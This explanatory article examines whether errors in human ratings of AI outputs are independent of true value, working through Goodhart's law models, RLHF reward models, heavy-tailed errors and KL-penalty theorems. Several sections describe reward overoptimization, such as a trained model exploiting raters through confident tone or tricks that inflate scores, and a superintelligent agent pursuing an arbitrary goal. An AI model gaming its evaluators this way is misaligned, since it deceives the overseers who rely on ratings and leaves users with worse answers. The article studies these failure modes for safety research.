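# Is the error in human ratings of AI outputs independent of their true value?

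## What does it mean to call a rating true value plus independent error?

Developers train conversational AI systems partly on human judgement. People score a system's answers, and training shifts the system towards the kind of answer that scored well. The scores are imperfect because a rater may be tired, may lack the knowledge to spot a mistake, or may like an answer for reasons that have little to do with its quality. A common mathematical model treats each score as the answer's true value plus an error, and assumes that the error is statistically independent of the value. Knowing how good an answer is would then not help predict how far, or in which direction, the rater has misjudged it. Researchers have used this assumption to derive exact results about what happens when developers train or select a system to score well. How closely human raters fit the assumption is contested.

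*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes the steps of the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers begin with a language model already trained on a large body of text. Human annotators judge a sample of answers, and the developers fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgements so that it can score answers nobody has read. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, and subtract a penalty for moving its output distribution away from that of the original model. This is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In many projects the annotators only pick the better of two answers, and the reward model turns their picks into a numerical scale.

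Suppose a rater scores answers out of ten. U is the rating an answer receives, and V is its true value, meaning how good it is by the standard the developers want the rating to measure. The error is X = U − V, so an answer that deserves a 6 and gets an 8 has an error of +2.

Because X is defined as U − V, the equation U = V + X holds for any rater. It holds for a rater who picks scores at random, and for one who gives every answer 10 − V, with an error of X = 10 − 2V. These two differ from a merely fallible rater in how X relates to V, since their error tends to be lower for better answers. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) first define the discrepancy as the measure minus the goal. They then make the substantive assumption, "for simplicity", that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

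Subtracting V from U also requires both to be on the same scale, and the choice of scale can affect whether the error depends on V. Suppose a cautious rater's scores move by half a point for every full point of true value, so that U = 5 + V/2 + noise, with noise independent of V. The error is then 5 − V/2 + noise, which depends on V. Doubling the rating and subtracting 10 gives V plus twice the noise, so the error is now independent of V. Stretching or shifting the scale can remove this kind of dependence, but not the kind that arises when a rater's scores rise steeply among poor answers and hardly at all among good ones. The independent-error model therefore assumes that, on some suitable scale, ratings rise one for one with true value, with the same scatter at every level.

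### Independent, unbiased, uncorrelated

"Independent", "unbiased" and "uncorrelated" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An error is independent of true value, V, if its whole distribution is the same at every V. It is unbiased if it averages zero at every V, even if its spread varies. It is uncorrelated with V if their covariance is zero, which rules out a straight-line trend but little else. In the table, true values of 4, 5 and 6 are equally common, and two errors in the same cell are equally likely.

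| Kind of error | X when V = 4 | X when V = 5 | X when V = 6 | Ratings at V = 4; 5; 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 | 3 or 5; 4 or 6; 5 or 7 |
| Unbiased, not independent | +2 or −2 | +1 or −1 | 0 | 2 or 6; 4 or 6; 6 |
| Uncorrelated, not unbiased | +1 | −2 | +1 | 5; 3; 7 |

If we keep only the answers with the highest rating, the first row leaves those rated 7, all of which are worth 6. In the second row, the highest rating is 6. All the answers worth 6 receive it, but so do half of those worth 5 and half of those worth 4, so the average true value of the selected group is 5.25. This happens even though the rater judges the best answers perfectly and is right on average about the others. In the third row, the correlation between error and true value is exactly zero, but the rater rates answers worth 5 lower than answers worth 4.

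An independent error with zero mean is always unbiased, and an unbiased error is always uncorrelated with V, but neither converse holds. An independent error need not have zero mean. For example, a rater who adds two points to every rating makes an independent error that doesn't change the ranking. An error can also depend on true value even when its mean and variance do not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but takes extreme values most often for the worst outputs. With this error, selecting more and more strictly for high ratings lowers expected true value without limit.

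The unbiased error defined above is classical error, which averages zero given the true score, so answers worth 6 get a 6 on average. Kroc and Zumbo, writing on measurement error in statistics, distinguish it from Berkson error, which averages zero given the observed data, so answers rated 6 are worth 6 on average.

### Independent across which outputs?

Independence between error and true value is a property of a population of answers, since a single answer has only one true value. The claim therefore means little until someone specifies the population. El-Mhamdi and Hoang imagine a large set of proposals, which might be research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network, and put a probability distribution over the set. For a language model, the natural choice is the base distribution, which is the distribution of outputs the model produces before anyone uses ratings to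 select outputs or train the model.

The choice matters because the same rater habit can produce error that is independent of true value for one model and dependent on it for another. Suppose a rater adds a point to any answer that contains a table. If the base model puts tables in a third of its answers regardless of their quality, the extra point is an independent error. If a different model uses tables mostly in its careful answers, the same rater's error rises with true value.

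Selecting answers by rating also changes the population, and can make true value and error dependent. Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If we keep only answers rated 1 or more, we drop those where both are 0, and the correlation between V and X in the rest is −0.5. This happens because an answer with a value of 0 is kept only if its error is 1. The independent-error model assumes independence only before optimisation, so finding strong dependence in a trained model's outputs does not by itself refute it.

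In the base distribution, if the error is independent of true value and has ε² times its variance, the correlation between rating and true value is 1/√(1 + ε²), as El-Mhamdi and Hoang note. For example, an independent error with half the standard deviation of true value gives a correlation of about 0.89. Many dependent errors could give the same correlation, so the correlation alone cannot show whether a rater's error is independent.

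### Random noise and systematic error

Ask ten people to score one answer and they will give different numbers. Ask ten thousand, and the average settles down, though not necessarily on the true value. Call the average it settles on T. The error then splits in two:

X = (U − T) + (T − V).

The first part is random rating noise. Averaging n separate ratings divides its variance by n, so enough ratings nearly remove it. The second part is systematic error, which more ratings do not reduce. Suppose an answer deserves a 4 because it cites a source that does not exist. If most raters never look the source up and the scores average 6.5, the error is +2.5, and it will remain even if the developers hire more such raters.

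How a rating divides into true value and error depends on what counts as rating the same thing again. Brennan (2004), in *Some Perspectives on Inconsistencies Among Measurement Models*, makes this point about educational testing, where different definitions of a replication lead to different figures for a test's reliability. If a repeat means asking the same rater again, that rater's habitual severity is part of the systematic component. If it means drawing another rater from the pool, severity varies from draw to draw and averages out with the noise. In generalizability theory, the extension of test theory that Brennan describes, the analyst makes this choice explicitly. For a writing assessment, the analyst estimates separate variances for the people tested, the essay prompts, the raters and every interaction among them (seven components in all), then specifies whether the raters are a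 fixed panel or a sample from a wider group. A blind spot shared by the whole pool is systematic in either case.

In psychology's classical test theory, error is uncorrelated with the true score because of how the true score is defined, so the result may not carry over to human ratings of AI outputs. In *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores*, Lord and Novick (1968) write an observed score as a true score plus an error, and define the true score as the expected value of the observed score over repetitions of the same measurement. The error therefore averages zero for each person, and so at every true score, which makes its covariance with the true score across people zero too. Brennan lists zero covariance as an assumption that treatments of the theory often add, but it follows from the definition. The repetitions are imaginary, because real people remember their earlier answers. Lord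 and Novick use a thought experiment in which someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, and washes his brain between questions.

No observation could contradict a result obtained this way, so we learn little about AI feedback from it. The theory's "true score" is T, the average rating, not the true value V. The guarantee therefore covers the noise, U − T, but not T − V, which is the part that matters once developers average many ratings or fit a reward model to them. It also doesn't guarantee that the noise is independent of T. If Mr Brown says yes with probability p, his true score is p and his error is unbiased, but the variance of his error is p(1 − p), which depends on his true score. It is largest when p is 1/2 and zero when p is 0 or 1.

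One could define the true value as the average rating. The economist Francis Edgeworth came close to this in 1888, when he proposed that the mean judgement of competent critics should count as the true judgement of a student essay. This definition seems right for some qualities, such as how funny a joke is to a given audience, but it is hard to accept for whether a proof is valid or a drug dose is safe. It also makes systematic error impossible by definition. Asking whether error is independent of V is meaningful only where the whole pool of raters could get V wrong.

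In RLHF, the language model is trained on scores from a reward model, not directly on human ratings. If R is the reward model's score, its error relative to true value also has two parts: R − V = (R − T) + (T − V). The first term is a new error that arises because the reward model learned from limited data and may score unfamiliar answers badly. The second is the raters' own systematic error, which a well-fitted reward model reproduces. When Kwa and colleagues explain why reward functions are always somewhat wrong, they cite insufficient data and human biases, among other factors, and these two roughly match the two terms. They write U for the reward model's score, so their X contains both terms. The terms need separate arguments because more training data shrinks R − T but doesn't change T − V, and because a reward model can make strange errors on gibberish that no human would share.

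### Where the model comes from

The independent-error model grew out of attempts to make Goodhart's law precise. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded the law as, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the ways this can happen into four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high measure also selects for the noise in it. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into regions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The causal kind comes from interventions that break the link between the two, and the adversarial kind comes from other agents with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional kind by writing the measure as the goal plus a normally distributed term with a fixed mean and variance. They do not state that this term is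 independent of the goal, but the formula does not let it vary with the goal. The independent-error model is a general form of the regressional kind and does not describe the other three.

Later authors kept the sum but dropped the requirement that the error be normally distributed. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues and El-Mhamdi and Hoang both proved results for errors with many different distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write M for the measure, G for the goal and ξ for the discrepancy, which correspond to U, V and X. Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice", and El-Mhamdi and Hoang concede that goal and discrepancy are probably not independent in the deployed algorithms they worry about. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) say that both papers rely on independence, and work out two cases without it. The decomposition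 into goal and discrepancy is still used, for instance in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which concerns limits on the optimisation of general-purpose AI.

When the error is independent, most of what these papers prove depends on the tails of X and V, meaning how fast extreme values become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential. The normal distribution is the standard example, since a normal error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 draws and six about once in a billion. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential; formally, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without bound for every t > 0. A Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1 is heavy-tailed, because doubling x always makes exceeding it only eight times rarer. A rater with errors like that would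 be slightly wrong about most answers and, very rarely, wrong by an enormous margin.

Strictly speaking, no reward model can have a heavy tail, because a language model with a finite context window can produce only finitely many outputs, so their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

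## What does the model predict when ratings are optimised?

A developer can optimise ratings by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest rating (best-of-n sampling), by keeping every answer whose rating clears some cut-off t, or by training. In each case we want to know how much true value comes with a high rating. If V and X are independent, normally distributed and have zero means, then

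E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

To see why, call the fraction k. V and kU both have covariance Var(V) with U, so V − kU is uncorrelated with U. Because the variables are jointly normal, V − kU is also independent of U. It therefore averages zero at every rating, so answers rated u are worth ku on average.

Suppose V has variance 1 and X has variance 4, so k = 1/5. An answer rated 5 is worth 1 on average, and the other 4 points are error. Ratings have a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24, and the largest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best-rated of 100 answers therefore gets a rating of about 5.6 and is worth about 1.1. The best-rated of 10,000 gets about 8.6 and is worth about 1.7.

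The top-rated answer is usually worth less than its rating, because it usually wins partly through an error in its favour. But it is still better than the average answer, which is worth 0, and sampling more answers keeps helping. A perfect rater would have found an answer worth 2.5 among the 100. The noisy rater gets 45% of that gain, a fraction equal to the correlation between U and V.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the formula for any means and points out that, under it, true value rises whenever the rating does. If true value falls in an experiment, either the errors have some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is present. More generally, *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) reviews a theorem, proved by Efron in 1965, that E[V | U = u] never falls as u grows if V and X are independent and the logarithms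 of their densities are concave. This covers normal, uniform and exponential distributions, though for some of these distributions true value does not keep rising without limit.

### Why the tails decide the limit

An answer with true value v reaches the cut-off t if its error is at least t − v. Selection therefore improves true value only to the extent that better answers reach the cut-off more often. The table shows how many times more likely an answer with true value 2 is to reach it than an answer with true value 0.

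| Error | t = 10 | t = 20 | t = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 110 | 15,000 | 300 million |
| Exponential, standard deviation 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Pareto, P(X > x) = 1/x³ | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Stricter selection separates good answers from mediocre ones more and more sharply when errors are normally distributed, but less and less sharply when they follow a Pareto distribution. With Pareto errors, almost every answer that passes a very high cut-off does so because of a rare, very large error, and good answers are barely more likely than bad ones to have such an error. This loss of separation occurs even though the Pareto error has the smallest standard deviation of the three, at about 0.87.

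How a high total of value and error is most likely to arise depends on the tails of their distributions. Two independent standard normal variables can sum to 10 as 5 + 5 or as 10 + 0, and the even split is e²⁵ times as probable because the normal density falls off increasingly fast. If both densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, a total of 100 is about 60 times as likely to come from 100 + 0 as from 50 + 50. So with light tails like the normal's, value and error both contribute to a high total, while heavy tails let one of them supply nearly all of it. Probability theorists call the heavy-tailed pattern the principle of a single big jump.

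Kwa and colleagues prove a theorem for each pattern. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors and has two further conditions:

- X is subexponential. This means that for two independent draws, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows, so that a huge sum nearly always comes from one huge draw. The property is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and Pareto and lognormal errors have it.
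- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0.

Under these conditions E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows. In the limit, selecting on the rating achieves nothing.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails, for which P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0. If V has no upper bound, E[V | U ≥ t] then grows without limit as t grows, whatever the shape of V's tail. To reach a rating of t, an answer worth less than c needs an error above t − c, while one worth more than c + 1 needs an error of at most t − c − 1. As t grows, the larger error becomes far rarer than the smaller one, so the share of selected answers worth less than c tends to 0, for every c.

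In the proof of Theorem 5, f is the density of V and Q(v) is the ratio in the table, P(X > t − v) / P(X > t). The average true value of the selected answers is ∫ v f(v) Q(v) dv divided by ∫ f(v) Q(v) dv, which would equal E[V] if Q were 1 everywhere. Kwa and colleagues choose a boundary h(t) that grows with t, but slowly enough that Q(h(t)) still tends to 1, and then split the values of V into four regions.

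- **V below −h(t).** Q is less than 1 here, and because V has a finite mean, this region contributes less and less as the boundary moves out.
- **V between −h(t) and h(t).** The tail of X is so flat that Q is close to 1 throughout. V keeps its original distribution, and this region supplies the whole of E[V] in the limit.
- **V between h(t) and t − h(t).** The rating reaches t only if V and X are both fairly large. With subexponential errors this is so rare, compared with one huge error, that it contributes nothing in the limit even though V can be almost as large as t.
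- **V above t − h(t).** V reaches the cut-off almost unaided. The condition on its tail makes this too rare to matter.

The same argument works with V and X swapped. If true value has the heavier tail by the same margin, the expected error returns to its average, and nearly all of a very high rating is true value.

Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536, giving the true value V twice the standard deviation of the error X. With normal errors, true value rose throughout. With lognormal errors and errors from Student's t distribution, it rose and then began to fall. In five of the six combinations of error and value distributions, the fall began at an n between a hundred and a few thousand. One combination paired a lognormal error with a t-distributed true value, and its decline can't be permanent, because a t distribution eventually has a heavier tail than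 any lognormal. A limit theorem can therefore predict the opposite of what happens at any realistic amount of selection.

### The exponential borderline

An exponential error with rate λ has P(X > x) = e^(−λx), so it is light-tailed by the usual definition. But it meets neither theorem's conditions, because it is not subexponential and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) stays at e^(−λ) instead of tending to 0.

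We can work this case out directly. The ratio Q(v) is e^(λv) for every cut-off above v, so selection multiplies the density of V by e^(λv), and raising the cut-off further doesn't change the multiplier. If V is standard normal, its density is proportional to e^(−v²/2). The product is e^(−v²/2 + λv), which is proportional to e^(−(v − λ)²/2), and that is a normal density with mean λ. Answers worth more than t, for which the ratio differs, are too rare to affect the result. So

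E[V | U ≥ t] → λ.

An exponential error with standard deviation 2 has λ = 1/2, so the expected true value never exceeds 0.5, however hard the developer selects. With a normal error of the same standard deviation, the expected true value was already 1.1 for the best of 100 answers. Subtracting 2 from every exponential error to make the mean zero doesn't change the 0.5 limit, because it only shifts the cut-off.

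The cap depends on true value having a lighter tail than the error. If V is also exponential, with rate μ > λ, selection changes its rate to μ − λ, so its mean rises from 1/μ to a limit of 1/(μ − λ). If μ ≤ λ, there is no cap.

So light-tailed errors are not always safe. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) also shows that the single big jump can occur with distributions that are not heavy-tailed. If the true value V is normal and the error X is exponential, the error makes up all but about λ points of any very high rating.

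### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same model to ask whether a higher rating still goes with a higher true value among the top fraction α of answers by rating. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between rating and true value in that group falls to zero as α shrinks, and strong if it becomes negative.

By this definition, even normally distributed errors produce a weak effect. Answers just above a high cut-off have nearly the same rating, so differences in rating indicate little about the remaining differences in true value. But the correlation falls slowly. If the error's standard deviation is a quarter of true value's, the correlation stays substantial down to roughly the top one in 3,000 answers. Expected true value also keeps rising with the cut-off, which is why Majka and El-Mhamdi relabel this case "benign". They reserve "weak" for cases where expected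 true value stays below some level short of its maximum, and "strong" for cases where it falls to its minimum. Their summary table lists every combination of independent light-tailed value and light-tailed error as benign, but the exponential case above is weak by their definition.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give an example with exponentially distributed error and true value uniform between 0 and 1. Once the cut-off passes 1, the correlation is exactly zero and expected true value stays constant, at 0.9 if the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and at 0.58 if it has a standard deviation of 1.

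Their strong case combines the same uniform true value with a power-law error. Expected true value rises, falls sharply, then returns to 0.5, where it started. The correlation turns negative because, under a power law, the larger the error an answer needs to clear the cut-off, the further it tends to overshoot. Suppose the error's density falls as x^(−3.5) and the cut-off is 10. An answer worth 0 that clears it has an expected rating of about 16.7, and an answer worth 1 has an expected rating of 16. Within the selected group, the higher-rated answers are therefore worse on average.

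Even when ratings and true value are highly correlated in the base distribution, selecting strictly for high ratings can lower expected true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 it may be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top 14%, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that true value has a maximum. When true value also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, the decline can begin at much stricter selection. In one of their examples, expected true value began to fall only around the top one in four million.

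They also tried a lognormal error numerically and found that expected true value rose, fell and rose again, though they warn that the computation may be unreliable. A lognormal error is subexponential and a uniform true value has no tail, so by Theorem 5 the expected true value must eventually return to 0.5, even if the second rise is real.

### Training with a KL penalty

Strict selection moves a model's outputs far from the base distribution. OpenAI explains in an introduction to best-of-n sampling that keeping only the outputs in some set produces a KL divergence of minus the logarithm of that set's base probability. Keeping the top one in a thousand gives a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural). One might hope that a KL penalty would rule out the extremes where heavy-tailed errors dominate.

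Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues shows that if ratings in the base distribution are heavy-tailed, some other distribution has an average rating as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base as small as you like. Such a distribution can be built by raising the total probability of outputs that score above a high threshold t to c/t, and scaling everything else down to fit. These outputs add at least about c to the average rating, since each scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)), where U is the rating of an output drawn from the base distribution. For a heavy-tailed rating, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

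Suppose P(U > x) = 1/x³, which gives an average rating of 1.5, and let c = 10. With t = 1,000, raising the probability of ratings above t from one in a billion to c/t = 1% raises the average to 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. With t at a million, raising that probability to only 0.001% gives the same average, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. With exponential tails, the divergence does not shrink to zero as t grows. It approaches λc, because the logarithm in it grows like λt, which cancels the t in c/t.

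Average true value gains almost nothing from this. By Theorem 2, a given KL divergence can move the average of a light-tailed quantity only a bounded amount, and a tiny divergence can hardly move it at all. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if true value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats can raise its average by at most σ√(2K). In the proof, the gain is at most K/s + sσ²/2 for every positive s, and choosing the s that minimises this expression gives the bound. With σ = 1, the 0.15 nats above could raise average true value by at most 0.55, and the 0.0003 nats by at most 0.024, while the average rating rose by 15 in both cases.

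Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. A language model builds a text one token at a time, and the reward model scores only the finished text, so for any distribution over finished texts there is a policy (a rule for choosing each next token) that produces it. The three theorems together imply that if ratings are heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies get extremely high ratings with negligible KL divergence from the base model, yet produce no more true value than it does. The theorems do not require the error to be independent of true value.

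These theorems show that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under a fixed penalty weight, rating and KL divergence would both grow, which could still allow true value to rise. They are more worried about systems that hold KL divergence near a target. In such systems, a model that has found a way to exploit the rater can raise its average rating with the least added KL divergence by making the exploit more extreme, and can offset that addition by letting the quality of its other answers fall.

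*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which penalises making rare outputs common more heavily. With a fixed limit on the divergence, the average rating then stays bounded for heavy-tailed ratings whose tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^a) for some positive a. This excludes power laws, and the guarantee covers the rating, not the true value.

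In Theorem 4, the optimistic counterpart, the developer maximises E[U] − β · KL, where β is the weight of the penalty. If true value V and error X are light-tailed, V has no upper bound and the rating U has a continuous distribution, then expected true value under the best policy should grow without limit as β falls to zero. V and X must also be independent, a requirement that Kwa and colleagues list in their discussion but omit from the formal statement. Without it, X could equal −2V, in which case U = −V and the best policy makes answers as bad as possible. The proof in their appendix is also too brief to rely on, since it assumes partway that the limit is infinite.

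The best policy multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(U/β) and rescales. Since e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β), this reweights V and X separately when they are independent, so V has the same distribution as if raters made no errors. The errors only increase the policy's KL divergence from the base model. In the normal example with variances 1 and 4, true value averages 1/β and error averages 4/β, so true value is again one-fifth of the average rating.

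This argument requires the average of e^(X/β) to be finite, so it fails for exactly exponential tails. For an exponential error with rate λ, the average is infinite once β is 1/λ or less. No best policy then exists, because a policy can always gain more from larger errors than it loses to the penalty, and the limit in Theorem 4 is undefined. As β falls towards 1/λ, the expected value of a standard normal V rises only to λ, the same cap as with a cut-off, while the expected error grows without bound. Theorem 4 therefore requires V and X to have tails lighter than every exponential, as normal variables do.

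| Theorem | Kind of optimisation | Needs independence? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Limited KL divergence | No |
| 4 | Best policy as the KL penalty shrinks | Yes |
| 5 and 6 | Ever higher cut-off | Yes |

### What "catastrophic" means here

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although in Theorem 5 true value ends at its starting level. The name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill while learning a new one.

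If errors are independent of true value, selecting only answers rated at least t can't push expected true value below its starting level, whatever the cut-off t. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier write-up of these results, gives a short proof. If the error X is fixed at some x, the answers that pass are those with V ≥ t − x, and discarding the lowest values of V can't lower its average. Because V is independent of X, the starting average is the same for every x, so the result holds for the selected group as a whole. The same reasoning covers best-of-n sampling and the best policy under a KL penalty, because both favour higher ratings and treat equally rated answers alike. Expected true value can still fall a long way from its peak, so a developer who selects too hard may lose all the gains from milder selection.

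True value can end below its starting level only if something else goes wrong. The error might depend on true value, with the worst answers overestimated most, or training might not treat equally rated answers alike. The second problem could do harm even when V and X are independent, because the base distribution contains some answers with low value and a huge error, and training might favour these over good answers with the same rating.

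*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that any meaningful definition of "catastrophic" must require performance below a baseline, the value attained if nobody deploys the agent. A return to the base model's average need not meet this stricter standard, although it could if the base model's outputs did more harm than good.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by the same three authors, describes one route to such an outcome. It considers settings in which most of the outcomes an agent could bring about are nearly worthless to people and much worse than the present state of the world. A robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and does little damage, but a superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something nobody would want. In such a setting, errors could be independent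 of true value across all the outcomes the agent can reach, and optimisation could return true value exactly to the average over those outcomes, as in Theorem 5, leaving people far worse off than when they started.

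## Why might the error be independent of true value?

The theorems about ever stricter cut-offs, and the optimistic theorem about a shrinking KL penalty, hold only if error and true value are independent. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) gave an early, informal account of the cut-off results and applied them to an example. In the example, a developer who wants an AI to write plans for making other AI systems safe draws documents at random, has a human rate them, and keeps only those with very high ratings. The post did not argue that the error in these ratings would be independent of true value, but Kwa gave an argument in the comments when a reader asked for one.

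Kwa divides the properties that raise a plan's rating into two groups. Some also make the plan good, such as a solution to the problem of keeping an AI willing to be switched off. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without making the plan better. If the properties in the second group are unrelated to whether the plan would work, they add an error that is independent of true value. Kwa calls this assumption reasonable for a toy model but says that real life probably violates it.

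### A model with separate features

Suppose a plan's true value is the sum of two features, accuracy f₁ and completeness f₂, so V = f₁ + f₂. Let g be the number of rating points the plan gains from its tone. A rater who judges the substance correctly but likes a confident tone gives

U = f₁ + f₂ + g,

so X = g. The error is independent of true value whenever g is independent of f₁ + f₂.

Now suppose the rater gives only half credit for completeness, so U = f₁ + 0.5·f₂ + g. The error becomes X = g − 0.5·f₂. If the three features are independent of one another,

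Cov(X, V) = Cov(g − 0.5·f₂, f₁ + f₂) = −0.5·Var(f₂).

Better plans tend to be more complete, so this rater tends to underrate them more.

Stretching the rating scale can remove the covariance between the error and true value V. If each feature has variance 1, multiplying the rating by 4/3 turns the error into (f₁ − f₂ + 4g)/3, which is uncorrelated with V. If the features are also normally distributed, this error is fully independent of V, and the independent-error model exactly describes the rater who underweights completeness. The underweighting still lowers the correlation between rating and true value from 0.82 to 0.71, so selection achieves a smaller share of the gain possible with a perfect rater.

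When features are not normally distributed, stretching the scale is not enough to make the error independent of true value. Leaving tone aside, suppose a plan is equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate, and equally likely to be complete or incomplete, with accuracy and completeness worth one point each. On the stretched scale, plans worth 0 are rated 0 and plans worth 2 are rated 2, but a plan worth 1 is rated 4/3 if it is accurate and 2/3 if it is complete. The error averages zero at each true value, but it still depends on true value because only plans worth 1 are rated with any error.

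Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums must be normally distributed. All the good features have a non-zero weight in the true value, V, so any that also have a non-zero weight in the error must be normally distributed if the error is independent of V. The rater must therefore give exactly the right weight, on some common scale, to every good feature that isn't normally distributed. This condition is much stronger than having some features that matter and others that only impress the rater.

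The features that merely impress raters may also be related to the ones that matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) points out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, a rater might give extra credit for citations because careful authors tend to include them. This extra credit is not part of true value, but it is higher for better answers, so Cov(X, V) = Cov(g, V) is positive.

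Independence also depends on the population of outputs. Thomas and Kwa imagine drawing from all strings of 10,000 bits, nearly all of which are gibberish. A text must be coherent to contain a sound plan or have an optimistic tone, so sound plans and optimistic tones tend to occur together in that population. Nearly all of a capable base model's answers are coherent, which removes this link and makes Kwa's argument more plausible.

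### Terms missing from the rating

In another discussion, under *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Kwa gave two reasons it is natural to treat the error as an added term. The rating may include terms that are not part of true value, such as ways to trick the overseer, and it may miss terms that are, for example because they arise only outside the training data.

Tricks of this kind correspond to g in the feature model, but parts of the true value that the rater misses behave differently. Let V = s + m, and suppose the rater sees only s, so U = s and X = −m. If s and m are independent, Cov(X, V) = −Var(m), so the error depends on true value. But the error is independent of the rating, so it is a Berkson error. Answers rated u have an average true value of u plus the mean of m, no matter how high u is or how heavy the tails of m are. Selection therefore works better than the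 independent-error model predicts, because true value rises by one point on average for each extra point of rating.

This reassuring result no longer holds if answers gain s at the expense of m. A commenter on the 2023 post describes a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which people value several features of the world, all of which draw on a limited resource. An optimiser whose objective includes only some of the features will sacrifice all the others. If answers in the base distribution already trade m for s, the two are negatively correlated there. If the trade appears only under optimisation, it can't be detected in the base distribution.

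Kwa also compared X with the residuals that statisticians study, because U is "some estimator's best estimate" of V and not just any variable correlated with it. But the residuals of a least-squares regression are generally correlated with the outcomes, even though they are uncorrelated with the predictions. If a regression explains 75% of the variance in true value, the error X has a correlation of −0.5 with V. The comparison therefore suggests that the error is unrelated to the rating, as with missing terms, but related to true value.

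### The demand for a realistic case

Thomas and Kwa ended their post by saying that a developer who plans to generate AI outputs and select among them by evaluation should have reason to believe that the evaluator's errors are light-tailed, that training differs importantly from selecting on high scores, or that dependence between error and value will help. rotatingpaguro, the commenter who had asked for a justification, thought this was close to no advice at all, because if additivity and independence are bad assumptions, the developer still needs an explanation of why training or dependence will work out well.

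Thomas replied that additivity is a matter of notation, since X is defined as U − V, but agreed that independence is "absolutely a strong assumption". He expected similar results to hold under much weaker conditions. This did not satisfy rotatingpaguro, who wanted to know which realistic situations would produce those conditions, and why.

rotatingpaguro did suggest one situation that would produce independence, namely a complex system subject to small disturbances. Small changes have roughly linear effects, so the effects add up. A sum of many small effects is roughly normal. Linear systems are also easy to analyse, so with enough effort people can account for everything except an error unrelated to the rest. But, as rotatingpaguro pointed out, the case of interest is strong optimisation, where the changes are not small.

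Suppose d units of extra detail add d points to an answer's rating and d − d²/10 points to its true value. Half a unit adds 0.5 to the rating and 0.475 to true value, an error of only 0.025. Ten units add 10 to the rating and nothing to true value. A developer who had studied only answers with little extra detail would have good evidence that ratings track true value almost perfectly.

The two also disagreed about whether Kwa's argument was circular. Kwa had said that if some property makes people approve of an output irrationally, the output is probably optimised for that approval, and the property is unlikely to have a huge effect on true value as well. rotatingpaguro asked whether he was assuming independence because it leads to Goodhart's law. Kwa replied that he was assuming very large errors would come from things like great rhetorical skill, or a trick that gets the rater to type an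 enormous number into the rating box, and that these would not affect true value much. He was less confident that properties with a huge effect on true value would leave the error unchanged, and expected to have to replace independence with the one-sided claim. He admitted that he chose independence partly because it made the proof easier.

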